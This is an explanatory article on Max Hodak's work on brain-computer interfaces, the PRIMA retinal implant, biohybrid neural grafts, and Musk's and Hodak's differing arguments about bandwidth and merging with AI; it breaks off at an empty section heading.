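# Max Hodak on brain-computer interfaces and the future with advanced AI

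## Hodak, Neuralink and Musk's argument for merging with AI

Max Hodak is an American biomedical engineer and entrepreneur who works on brain-computer interfaces. He helped Elon Musk start the implant company Neuralink in 2016, ran it day to day until early 2021, and then founded Science Corporation, which sells a retinal implant in Europe and is developing implants for the brain. Hodak argues that brain-computer interfaces will change human life about as deeply as advanced AI will. Musk built Neuralink on a more specific argument, that people will need these devices to keep up with AI. The two arguments are easy to confuse because Hodak was Neuralink's president for four years.

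### What a brain-computer interface does

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, writes signals into it, or does both. Hodak uses the term broadly, to include retinal implants and cochlear implants, which restore hearing, although neither kind enters the brain. Medical researchers also use it this way. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* lists an early trial of the retinal chip that Science now sells. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* interview (March 2026), Hodak described the brain as enclosed in the skull, with everything a person senses or does passing through the cranial and spinal nerves. On this view, a device can reach the brain from outside it by putting the right signals on those nerves.

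Reading brain activity starts with electrodes that pick up the electrical spikes of neurons. In a paralysed patient, surgeons usually place them in the primary motor cortex, the strip of brain that commands the muscles. A neuron there is often only two connections away from a muscle, so its firing corresponds to something an engineer can recognise, such as the torque at a joint. When the patient tries to move a hand, software matches the spikes to the intended movement and moves a cursor. The brain also adapts to the device. Hodak says that in the first experiments, researchers assigned one neuron to move the cursor up and another to move it down, without fitting a model, and the brain learned to use them.

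Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it, because the device has to produce a pattern that the brain can interpret. Hodak's example is the Argus II, an earlier retinal implant from Second Sight, which stimulated the 1.5 million cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. By that stage the retina has compressed the picture from some 150 million light-sensitive cells into a code of edges, motion and colour, and nobody knows how to write that code cell by cell. Patients saw separate flashes and had to work out whether they formed, say, an A or an H. Science's implant stimulates the bipolar cells, one stage earlier, where the signal still resembles the image. The choice of cell is probably not the whole explanation. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) also blames the wide spacing of the Argus II's electrodes.

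As of 2026, cochlear implants let deaf people hear. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, can move a cursor by thought. In October, Jin (2026) reported in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink had trained an AI model on 50,000 hours of brain signals, and that cursor control with the implant was now faster than that of able-bodied people. In March, Hodak had told Y Combinator that a keyboard and mouse outperformed the motor implants he had seen, and that he would not have brain surgery to get such an implant. Neuralink's result supersedes that comparison for cursor control, but does not cover typing or speech. Hodak expects severely disabled people to get implants first and older people to follow, since most people eventually become patients as they age.

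### From Duke to Science

Hodak grew up programming and studied at Duke University, where he began working on BCIs in monkeys in 2008. The laboratory did not usually take undergraduates, so he joined through an independent study in the chemistry department. After college he founded Transcriptic, a robotic laboratory that scientists could operate over the internet. Early in 2016 Sam Altman emailed him to ask who should run a BCI company that Musk was starting. Hodak first thought of some friends at MIT, then about an hour later of himself. A changing group that included several people he knew from Duke met roughly once a week through the second half of that year and became Neuralink. Hodak left his post at Transcriptic in 2017 to join. Kahn and Vanian (2022), in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup*, report that Musk kept the main powers of a chief executive but seldom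 visited, while Hodak led operations. Former employees told them that relations between the two men worsened as the company fell behind Musk's timetable. Hodak's presidency ended in early 2021, according to Scientific American's *Max Hodak*, and he founded Science the same year.

Hodak traces his interest in the brain partly to *The Matrix*, a film about people unknowingly living in a simulation. The simulation attracted him because building things in the physical world is hard, since space is short and people fight over resources. He reasoned that if a simulated world could be indistinguishable from the real one, the organ that matters is the brain, and "all the rest of it is replaceable". Science's smallest project follows from the same reasoning. It is a portable machine meant to do the work of failing organs by circulating and oxygenating blood. Hodak gave this account in 2026, so it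 may be tidier than what he thought as a student. Still, he was doing BCI research eight years before Neuralink existed, and the motive he names has nothing to do with competition from AI.

### PRIMA

Science's main product is PRIMA, an implant for people who have lost their central vision to geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration. The disease kills the light-sensitive cells in the middle of the retina. Daniel Palanker of Stanford University developed the original device, and Science acquired it by buying a small European company. The chip measures 2 by 2 millimetres, has 378 light-powered pixels and sits under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector beams the picture onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel turns the light into an electric pulse that excites nearby bipolar cells. Patients see a small field in black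 and white.

The main trial's results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025. Surgeons at 17 European sites implanted the chip in 38 people. A year later, Holz and colleagues could test 32 of them, and 26 (81%) could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. The average gain was 25.5 letters, or about five lines. Some of that gain comes from the camera's zoom, which let patients read smaller print by magnifying it. Without zoom, their acuity was about 20/417, the limit set by the size of the chip's pixels. Nineteen people had a total of 26 serious adverse events, most of which occurred soon after surgery and were short-lived.

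The trial had no control group, and Science both designed it and analysed the data. Answers to a questionnaire about daily life showed no change, though the study was too small to rule one out. So there is good evidence that PRIMA lets people read letters they could not read before, but much less evidence about how this affects their lives. In October 2026 Science Corp. (2026) announced that the average gain had reached 29 letters after three years. That average covers only 18 people, and it would rise without any further improvement in vision if those who benefited least stopped attending.

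On 22 July 2026 Science Corp. announced that PRIMA had received its CE mark, the European safety certification, which allows sales in 30 countries. American approval is still pending. Stan (2026), in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*, reports that the company raised another $400 million in November, bringing its total since 2021 to more than $900 million. Science did not disclose a valuation, but an unnamed person familiar with the deal told TechCrunch it was $3.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*. Some of the money will go to the company's biohybrid implant, which uses lab-grown neurons to connect electronics to the brain.

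### Musk's argument

Musk showed Neuralink's technology to the public on 16 July 2019, at an event in San Francisco. The case he made there, and has gone on making, comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will surpass people, even if it turns out to be friendly.
2. People already depend on computers, but they exchange information with them very slowly.
3. A much faster channel would let people take part in what AI does.

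Conclusion: someone should build that channel, and people should be free to use it.

Musk's argument doesn't require AI to be hostile. He has often warned of catastrophe, but at the launch he said that "even under a benign AI, we will be left behind", in the wording of SiliconANGLE (2019). The worry is that people would lose their influence over events, even if nobody harmed them. According to Inverse's *Neuralink*, Musk also told the audience, "This is not a mandatory thing!" and predicted that the technology would be important on the scale of a civilisation.

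People communicate with computers slowly, by typing, pressing buttons and moving a mouse. In a September 2026 interview with China's state broadcaster, Musk estimated that people exchange at most about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions with each other, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business-news summary of the interview. He said that for an AI working at that speed, talking with a person would be like a person talking to a tree.

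Musk said in 2019 that with a high-bandwidth interface, people could "go along for the ride". The Rooster's slightly longer transcription also includes the words "the option of merging with AI". Merging here means fast exchange of information between a person and an AI system, and the argument does not depend on the two sharing one experience. The phrase "go along for the ride" is a significant concession, because it suggests that people would probably not be in control.

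In the 2019 version of Musk's argument, the benefit was that people would share in the abilities of AI. In the 2026 version, he says that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines, meaning how well AI does what people want. An AI that understood its users better would be worth having even if those users gained no abilities. But this argument assumes that AI goes wrong because people cannot tell it what they want quickly enough, and a faster connection would not improve the aims of an AI that had different ones.

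The older version also has a gap between the second premise and the third. A slow channel only holds people back if they could use a faster one. *Wiring the Brain for AI*, a commentary on the launch, points out that computers can already display text much faster than anyone can read it, and that many people type faster than they can organise their thoughts. The limit may be how fast the brain processes information. Each of Musk's premises could sound plausible on its own, but the conclusion would still not follow if "faster" refers to the connection in one place and to the person in another.

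It is also uncertain whether anyone can build such an interface. In 2019 Musk hoped to have implants in paralysed people by the end of 2020, but in January 2022 Neuralink still lacked permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to implant anyone. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, told Kahn and Vanian that the hardware was "damn impressive" but that Neuralink, unlike Tesla or SpaceX, faced "fundamental science problems". According to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), Musk concedes that today's devices are very far from the interface he has in mind and mostly test whether the technology is feasible.

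### What Hodak said at Neuralink, and what he says now

Hodak was also on stage at the 2019 launch, but the press mostly picked up his remarks on engineering and regulation. He told KQED that Neuralink would ask the FDA for an early feasibility study, a small first trial in people. Discover reported that the first patient would get four chips and later users perhaps as many as ten. Dezeen's *Elon Musk's Neuralink implant will "merge" humans with AI* repeats his comment that surgeons would have to drill through the skull for now, though the company hoped to use a laser one day.

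Hodak said he had at first doubted that the ideas could become reality, but that Musk's approach had won him over. He added that anyone who tells Musk something is impossible has to be careful: "It better violate a law of physics" (Financial Times, 2019). These remarks show that Hodak changed his mind about feasibility, but not whether he also accepted Musk's reason for building the device.

According to Kahn and Vanian, Neuralink's founders disagreed about the company's purpose. In their account, Hodak thought medical treatment was important but wanted a device with broad appeal, while Musk's ultimate goal was to empower the able-bodied. These positions are not far apart, but the account draws on former employees, and Hodak declined to give the reporters a statement. He also revealed little when he posted about leaving in May 2021, writing that he had learned a great deal and remained "a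 huge cheerleader for the company". He answered "Same" when someone replied that it seemed too early for a leader to go, with no product on the market.

This record is thin, and Hodak has done relatively few interviews over the years, according to Core Memory, a podcast that later interviewed him. That limits what anyone can claim about a change in his views. Musk made the remarks about falling behind AI and going along for the ride. A company president who talks about surgery at a product launch may agree with the founder's philosophy, disagree with it, or just be presenting his part. Hodak's statements since leaving can therefore be compared with what Musk said in 2019, but not safely with what Hodak believed then.

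In March 2026, Hodak gave Y Combinator a sympathetic account of Musk's motive. He said Musk saw what was coming in AI earlier and much more clearly than most people, and concluded that it must not develop as something separate from humanity. The question was how to use AI to "upgrade humanity rather than get left behind". Hodak added that humans dominate the planet and keep apes, their closest living relatives, "in glass boxes so they don't go extinct". He took this as evidence that a greater intelligence can be very dangerous to a lesser one. The comparison is harsher than anything in Musk's remarks about benign AI, although the keepers in it are trying to protect the apes.

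Hodak was recalling events from about ten years earlier, and he has since started a rival company. He may have been repeating an argument he heard from Musk in 2016, or he may have added the comparison with apes himself to explain Musk's worry to a 2026 audience. He is more definite that Neuralink began with no particular technical idea, only the motive and a plan to gather the smartest people Musk could find. The flexible threads that Neuralink now implants came out of their later discussions.

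## What more bandwidth could and could not do

Musk's argument is based on how slowly people exchange information with computers. Hodak agrees that people are slow, but he does not expect an implant to let them convey their thoughts faster. Both positions depend on bandwidth, the number of bits a channel carries per second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to pick one out of about a thousand.

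### How fast people and implants communicate

In a talk released by Moonshots Podcast (2025), Hodak put spoken language at about 40 bits per second and conscious attention at about 10. He said the best published rate for moving a cursor with an implant was about 7, while electrodes inside blood vessels reached only half a bit per second because they sit further from the neurons. In an interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, *What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?* (2025), he gave a higher rate for decoding speech from brain signals, crediting a group at the University of California, Davis, with 20 to 25 bits per second.

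The figure of 40 comes from comparing languages. People speak some languages quickly, with little information in each sound, and others slowly, with more, and the overall rates of information are similar. Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives the same number but specifies that it applies to transcribed speech, which leaves out tone of voice. Angle founded and runs Paradromics, which makes a competing implant.

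The figure of 10 bits per second matches an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. By Angle's account, they found that perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits per second across many tasks, so 10 is better read as a typical value than as a ceiling. The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026) mentions that Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times Neuralink's first reported performance. That puts Neuralink's early results at around 10 or a little less, which is roughly consistent with the figure of 7.

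Implants have improved since then. Neuralink's cursor control overtook that of able-bodied people in October 2026, so the figure of 7 is out of date. In June, Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) described Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS and can now talk through an implant for twelve hours at a stretch. Speech that fluent should be approaching 40 bits per second, although this is inferred rather than measured. Paradromics' figure of 200 is the highest in circulation, but people speak at only 40, so it presumably describes the hardware's capacity rather than a user's speech. The company's trial aims to restore speech, and University of Michigan Health enrolled its first participant.

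### What Hodak wants bandwidth for

Hodak said on Moonshots that he doesn't think of high-bandwidth implants "in terms of communicating faster". A message of 1,200 bits, about as much as someone says in half a minute, illustrates why.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time for 1,200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | 0.5 | 40 minutes |
| Cursor control, early 2025 | 7 | 171 seconds |
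| Speech decoding, early 2025 | 20–25 | 48–60 seconds |
| Ordinary speech | 40 | 30 seconds |
| A 10-megabit link | 10,000,000 | 0.12 milliseconds |
| The receiver's attention | 10 | 120 seconds |

The 10-megabit link delivers the message almost instantly, but the person at the other end still needs time to take it in. The estimate of two minutes is too high, because listeners keep up with speech. Much of what people say is predictable from context, so a listener probably has less than 40 bits per second of new information to absorb. Correcting for this shortens the estimate, but the delay still comes from the person.

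Musk wants a faster channel so that people can keep pace with AI, whereas Hodak expects the pace of communication to stay about the same and wants the channel for things that language cannot carry. Vision and hearing already bring far more than 40 bits per second into the brain, but nothing comparable comes out. People can imagine pictures and sounds but can only describe, draw or hum them, and an implant might export them directly. It might also add new areas of cortex, the brain's outer layer, to supply skills, knowledge or memory. It might even add a new sense, and in the interview with Eagleman, Hodak gives the example of directly perceiving a three-dimensional field measured by remote sensors. Finally, people might exchange words or symbols at the same rate as now, but with more information in each one.

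The last of these uses is the least clear. The podcast's host compared it to sending a Chinese character instead of a letter, but that comparison works against the idea because, by Hodak's own account, languages that pack more into each unit get through fewer units per second. A better reading is that the same word can call up more in someone who knows more. "Inflation" means more to an economist than to a child, though it takes as long to say. On that reading, the gain comes from what the receiver knows, so the third use depends on the second.

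### Why wires may not scale

Hodak's ideal implant is a thirteenth cranial nerve. People have twelve pairs, and Hodak regards PRIMA as an interface to the second, the optic nerves. A thirteenth would be living tissue like the others, but it would end in a USB port instead of an eye or a muscle. He had the idea in college, when nobody could have built it.

He wants this nerve to match the corpus callosum, the nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. He told Eagleman that the corpus callosum has about 100 million fibres and probably carries "only tens of megabits" per second. He did not explain the estimate, which works out at less than one bit per second per fibre.

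Hodak objects to reaching that bandwidth with wires because the brain has no empty space for them. Every electrode inserted kills cells and causes some bleeding. Thinner wires help only up to a point. As a recording wire shrinks, its electrical resistance rises until the neuron's signal can't be distinguished from noise. A stimulating electrode that is too small starts to split the brain's water into hydrogen and oxygen.

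Hodak has given figures for the damage twice. In *Biohybrid neural interfaces*, a November 2024 Science Corporation essay, he wrote of destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000. In the Moonshots talk, he spoke of destroying 50,000 to record from 500. At those ratios, 10 to 1 and 100 to 1, recording from a million neurons would destroy either 10 million or 100 million cells.

The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so those losses would be about 0.06% and 0.6% of the total. They matter more than these percentages suggest because they would fall in the areas the implant is supposed to use. At about 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, 10 million neurons fill the volume of a pea and 100 million that of a large grape. A surgeon might accept this in a paralysed patient, as Hodak says, but hardly in a healthy one.

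The range of independent figures includes both of Hodak's ratios and extends well beyond them. In *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) used the dimensions of published devices to calculate the "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded. It was about 190 to 290 for the stiff, comb-like arrays used in most BCI patients, and 1.5 to 8 for very thin flexible probes, which surgeons insert with a removable stiff guide. With the best of these probes, recording a million neurons would destroy 1.5 million, so Hodak's ratios are not a fixed limit.

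The argument is much stronger about density. If an array kills ten neurons for each one it records, it can record at most one in eleven of the neurons in the tissue it affects. Even if it killed only 1.5 for each one recorded, it could record at most two in five. Kaszás and colleagues want that ratio below 0.05 and conclude that the physics of insertion sets a fundamental limit on how densely electrodes can be packed. So wires could perhaps sample a million neurons scattered across the cortex, but they could not record most of the neurons in one region. This limit matters for the more ambitious uses, but not for restoring speech, which existing implants do with far fewer neurons.

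### How a biohybrid implant works

Science's answer is to let cells do the reaching. In its biohybrid implant, the lab-grown neurons send fibres into the brain while their cell bodies stay in the device. Hodak describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Technicians grow neurons from stem cells and edit them so that the patient's immune system ignores them. This means suppressing some surface proteins and adding others. Starting from each patient's own cells would avoid the problem, but would take many months and cost over a million dollars per person.

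2. They add a gene for a light-sensitive channel, so that a flash of light makes the cell fire. They can also add a kill switch, which destroys the graft if the patient takes a particular small molecule.

3. They load the neurons into a chip in a gel that holds them in place. Each neuron sits between a tiny light, which stimulates it, and an electrode, which records it. Using light in one direction and electricity in the other keeps the two signals from interfering.

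4. A surgeon opens the skull and lays the chip on the brain's surface. The neurons send out fibres, which push between the existing cells and form synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.

5. At first the fibres connect almost everywhere. After four to six weeks, connections that carry little activity withdraw. Hodak finds this promising because the signals sent through the device might then shape its wiring.

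In early 2025 each layer of the chip had 4,000 lights and 4,000 electrodes, and Science was stacking layers to reach hundreds of thousands. Hodak expects a million neurons to form about a billion synapses.

Those numbers are large, but smaller than the corpus callosum's. A million neurons is one for every hundred fibres in Hodak's count. To carry tens of megabits per second together, each neuron would have to carry tens of bits per second, many times what he attributes to a callosal fibre. Science Corporation talks about scaling to "millions of neurons", which would narrow the gap but not close it. Hodak also told Eagleman that he would not call the immune problem solved, although he thinks imperfect hiding from the immune system will be enough in the brain, where immune reactions tend to be milder.

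### Results in mice and plans for people

Science published its first test in November 2024. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues took neurons from mouse embryos and spun them into grids of wells 10 micrometres wide, each meant for a single cell. The grids held about 90,000 neurons on average. The team fixed each grid to a glass window and placed it on the brain of an adult mouse, with the cells facing down.

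Three weeks after surgery, 52% of the wells across 13 implants held a neuron that glowed under the microscope. In comparable grids examined before surgery, 77% of the wells contained a cell. The team could not follow the same wells through surgery, so these figures give only an approximate survival rate. By comparison, fewer than a quarter of injected neurons usually survive. Fibres had grown into the upper cortex, and a few reached the deeper layers.

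The researchers then tested whether the mice could use the graft. When a mouse poked its nose into a central port, a light either flashed onto the grafted neurons or stayed off. The mouse then indicated whether the light had flashed by choosing the left or right port for a drink of water. Five of nine mice learned the task within three weeks, as did six of seven in a comparison group whose own neurons had been made light-sensitive. The successful mice in both groups took about nine and a half days. No mouse learned the task in three control groups of four: mice with an empty grid, mice whose grafted cells lacked the light-sensitive gene, and mice whose own neurons carried only a fluorescent marker.

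These controls make it unlikely that the mice were just responding to the sight of the flash. But the task was very easy. One light hit the entire graft at once, and mice can detect the firing of a few hundred neurons, so the result is weak evidence of how well the graft had connected. The best sessions averaged 0.25 bits per second, with a peak of 0.7. The experiment also skipped several steps of the planned device. The cells came from embryos of the same mouse strain, so they did not need to be hidden from the immune system, and the implant had no electrodes. Brown and colleagues also could not rule out that the signal reached the brain by some route other than synapses.

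A Neuralink patent provides evidence that signals can be read from grafted neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) reports that the patent, granted on 17 November 2026, covers a brain interface made from transplanted neurons. Its twelve inventors include Hodak and Alan Mardinly, who founded Science together. Eleven mice learned to raise and lower a tone by changing the activity of selected grafted neurons, which the researchers watched through a microscope. As a group, the mice beat chance by the third day. Sending information in worked less well, with three of seven mice reaching the required score. Neuralink first applied for the patent in September 2021, so these experiments are older than Science's and show that Hodak was already working on living interfaces at Neuralink.

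In the Moonshots talk, Hodak said that Science was training monkeys and hoped to give them grafts within a few months. A year and a half later, Inside BCI's comparison of the two companies' animal work still covered only mice. If there is a delay, it is not surprising, because Hodak had told Eagleman that each change of species means redoing much of the biology.

No person had received a biohybrid implant as of April 2026, according to The Next Web. Science's first brain sensor for people will be a pea-sized chip with 520 electrodes and no neurons. *Science Appoints Murat Günel, MD, as Medical Director for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Hodak, 2026) announced that Hodak had put Günel, a Yale neurosurgeon, in charge of the surgical programme. Günel plans to rest the chip on the brains of patients who already need their skulls opened, for instance after a stroke. He called a start in 2027 "optimistic".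 The trial would test whether the chip is safe and picks up usable signals, but it would not test grafts.

Hodak's forecasts for the first human graft have moved earlier. In the February 2025 interview he expected it around 2030. By the Moonshots talk he thought a new collaboration would make it happen much faster, and that the patient would almost certainly have had a stroke. In November 2026 he told Bloomberg that he hoped to test a device with living neurons in a person within 16 months, or by about March 2028. He said that Science had chosen a first disease but did not name it. The new date is about two years earlier than his original one, but Dina reported the same week that the company was still designing its first human trials.

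### Whether bandwidth is the limit

Zheng and Meister conclude that an implant needs to carry only a few bits each way, because the senses take in around a gigabit per second and people act on only 10 bits per second. In passages that Angle quotes, they suggest describing the surroundings to blind people in words and letting paralysed people direct a robotic exoskeleton by voice. Most patients could use either without surgery.

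Angle accepts the numbers. He says an implant with complete access to someone's thoughts could transmit every intention over a 1959 modem at 100 bits per second. But finding a simple intention in the brain can still require a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Controlling a body also takes more information than deciding what to do with it. Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even if the body is simplified to 14 joint groups with ten positions each, updated ten times a second.

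Angle's main reply is that bandwidth matters for experience. Someone who played golf by sending text commands to a robot would miss nearly everything that makes golf worth playing. Angle sells high-bandwidth implants and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to dispute for patients. Few sighted people would exchange their sight for a spoken description of their surroundings. The argument supports restoring lost senses in full, but it does not show that a wider channel would make a healthy person more capable.

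In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, the neurologist Mijail Serruya argues that bandwidth is not what limits intelligence. Bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours, so they take in and put out information at similar rates. The difference lies in the internal organisation of the brain, and in his words, "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." Serruya was answering investors in consumer implants, not Hodak. His comparison shows only that bandwidth is not enough by itself, and a human brain might still be able to use more. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who expects extra channels to increase intelligence.

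Neither objection weakens Hodak's view of communication much, because he already concedes that people would not convey thoughts faster. The objections are a bigger problem for exporting mental images. If people attend to about 10 bits per second, a picture in the mind may hold much less detail than it seems to, and even a perfect recording of it might be sparse. Nobody will know until someone decodes imagined pictures well enough to check. A sparse image could still be useful, since it might show a layout or a face that the person imagining it cannot put into words.

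Serruya's objection is strongest when applied to new brain areas, although he and Hodak partly agree. Serruya thinks real enhancement would need a second structure with properly organised circuits that develops alongside the brain. A graft that grows in and prunes its connections is at least a step in that direction. But a sheet of neurons is not yet a working area of cortex, and the medical record is discouraging. Hodak himself wrote in a 2024 essay that doctors who transplanted neural tissue into patients often found that it survived and connected, and that "nothing noticeable typically changes with the patient". Those grafts had no electronics attached, but Science has yet to show that connecting them to a computer makes the difference. Its evidence so far is that five mice could tell whether a light was on.

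Hodak also wants the bandwidth of the corpus callosum because he suspects that a wide enough link could join two brains in one shared experience. These objections about how fast people can speak or pay attention do not settle whether that is possible.

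## What Hodak means by merging

In the interview *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), the host asked whether people would one day merge with AI. Hodak replied that "you have to kind of be specific about what that means". He has two things in mind. The first is translation, in which a device converts brain activity into the representations an AI model uses, and converts the model's representations back into brain activity. The second is shared experience, in which two brains, or a brain and a machine, come to have a single point of view. Translation would be enough for Musk's case for keeping up with AI.

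### Translating between brains and AI models

A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, and a scientist can write it down as a long list of numbers. Hodak described one visual area, the inferotemporal cortex, to Y Combinator. There, one pattern stands for a vase, another for the Eiffel Tower and another for a zebra. The patterns form a map of possible objects. AI models contain maps of the same kind, which engineers call latent spaces. Hodak regards recorded brain activity as "just another latent" that software could translate into a model's map.

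Translation would be much easier if the two maps already had similar layouts. Engineers could then line them up using a few known landmarks, and the remaining points would fall roughly into place. Otherwise they would have to learn the correspondence item by item. Hodak says the layouts are similar and cites *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, because pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should recover that world's structure. Convergence should increase with scale, because few representations work well for many tasks and large models are more likely to find them.

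To test this, Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, found each item's nearest neighbours on each model's map, and counted how many neighbours the two maps had in common. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, so the maps had fewer than two neighbours in ten in common. This is far from complete agreement, but well above the 0.01 or so that chance alone would give with about a thousand items.

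Hodak overstates this result. He told his interviewer that different models "converge to the same representations", and that the brain has found them too. Huh and colleagues write that the representations are similar, not the same. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that Huh and colleagues also discuss brains only briefly, as additional support.

Some of the original evidence turned out to be an effect of model size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that wide models can look similar even when their representations are unrelated. Deep models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. To correct for both effects, the team mismatched the captions and pictures and measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the correlation between a language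 model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. So the representations of better models increasingly match in which things are alike, but there is little evidence that they match in how far apart things are. Gröger and colleagues call this a refinement of the hypothesis, not a refutation.

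Another objection is that a correlation between two patterns does not show what either one represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious, and recommends testing what models do with their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports such a test. For each word, the researchers found the direction on a model's map that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then took a word's direction from a language model trained only on text, rotated it to fit a model that also handles images, and added it to one region of a picture. The second model changed its answer about which object was in that region, but not its answers about other regions. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the borrowed representation works in the second model. It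 also suggests a closer match than Gröger and colleagues found, since a rotation leaves all distances unchanged.

Researchers also dispute whether one true representation explains the agreement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. In Huh and colleagues' account, the underlying reality is a set of events with certain probabilities, which is not itself a representation that anything could converge on. Hodak likes the idea that models are learning "something kind of deep about the universe", but translation only requires the maps to match, whatever the reason.

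The evidence from brains is newer. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a method that rotates one person's map onto another's without being told which brain responses belong to the same picture. On 515 pictures that both people had seen, it matched responses better than methods that went through an AI model's map. *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) describes converting one person's brain scans and feeding them into software trained on another person's, without retraining it. In *MindAlign* (2026), researchers aligned brain scans of five people with a language model's map and generated text from speech the participants imagined while looking at photographs. Some of the text may reflect what they saw rather than the speech they imagined.

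All of these experiments translate out of the brain. Nobody has written an AI model's representation into a person's cortex. Huh and colleagues also expect two representations to converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information, which limits what translation could carry. They doubt, for example, that language can capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. A translator would presumably work better for things that everyone's brain represents alike than for private associations and memories.

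Matching maps would not show that an AI model has experiences. Huh and colleagues discuss language models that arrange colours much as people perceive them, although the models were trained on text and never received visual input. The models recovered the relations between colours from the way people write about them, and their maps would look the same whether or not the models experienced anything.

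### From two hemispheres to two brains

The brain processes colour, movement and sound in different places, but when a bluebird flies past, to use Eagleman's example, people perceive one bird. The binding problem is the question of how the activity of billions of separate neurons becomes one experience. Hodak's essay *The binding problem* (December 2025) bases an argument for merging on this question. Each hemisphere handles half of the visual scene, but a person sees a single scene, and the corpus callosum connects the two hemispheres. Conjoined twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, share some of their experience. The essay argues that a radio could replace the corpus callosum, because it carries electrical pulses, and so an implant with enough bandwidth could bind separate brains.

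Surgeons used to cut the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In classic experiments, patients who saw a picture on the left would say that there was nothing there, while their left hand picked out the matching object. Hodak told Eagleman that such patients give the impression of two agents in one head. If cutting this connection creates a second agent, then connecting two people's brains might merge them into a single agent.

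That reading of the experiments is disputed. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, studied two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. Both could report a shape anywhere in view and indicate its location much better than chance, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

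This conclusion is based on only two patients, but if it is right, the corpus callosum lets the hemispheres compare what they see, and something else makes the person one subject. Copying the callosum's bandwidth would then not be enough to join two people. The connections below the cortex, which surgeons leave intact, might be what unifies the person. That would partly support Hodak's argument, because the twins' bridge is also below the cortex. However, the hemispheres also share a body and have developed together since before birth, and a cable between two adults would provide neither of these conditions.

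The twins are Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006. Hodak told Y Combinator that they can to some degree see through each other's eyes, and can coordinate on a task without speaking. In the New York Times Magazine article *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, Susan Dominus (2011) reported the family's story that Krista likes ketchup, Tatiana does not, and Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Most of what the public knows about the twins comes from the family, journalists and film-makers. Hodak says that nobody has studied them in the depth he would like.

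These reports support sharing, but not merging. Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness* describes one taste or touch as producing two copies of the same experience, one in each girl. That could be ordinary transmission, with each brain producing its own experience from a common signal. Hodak asks whether a twin sees her sister's view as an extra visual field or as something more like imagination, and whether the bridge binds the two brains or just sends information between them. The Hogans' brains have been connected all their lives, and they are still two people. Hodak notes that each girl seems to have her own inner voice and does not mistake her sister's thoughts for her own.

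The timing of the twins' connection also matters. Hodak told Y Combinator about people born with cataracts who had them removed as adults and could make no sense of what they saw, because their brains had missed a critical period. He said the limits on change are especially clear in the connections between brain areas. The twins' bridge formed before birth, whereas a couple would get an implant decades later. Hodak also points out that an adult can learn to control almost any recorded cortical neuron within minutes, so two linked adults could probably learn to use each other's signals, though they would still be translating them.

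If experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, replacing the cable with a radio is the least troublesome step, because a neuron responds the same way to the same input whether the pulse began nearby or in another building. If experience depends on some other physical property of brain tissue, such as its electric field, relaying the pulses might leave that property out. Hodak cannot rule this out, because he also believes that the physics is incomplete.

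### A theory of unified experience

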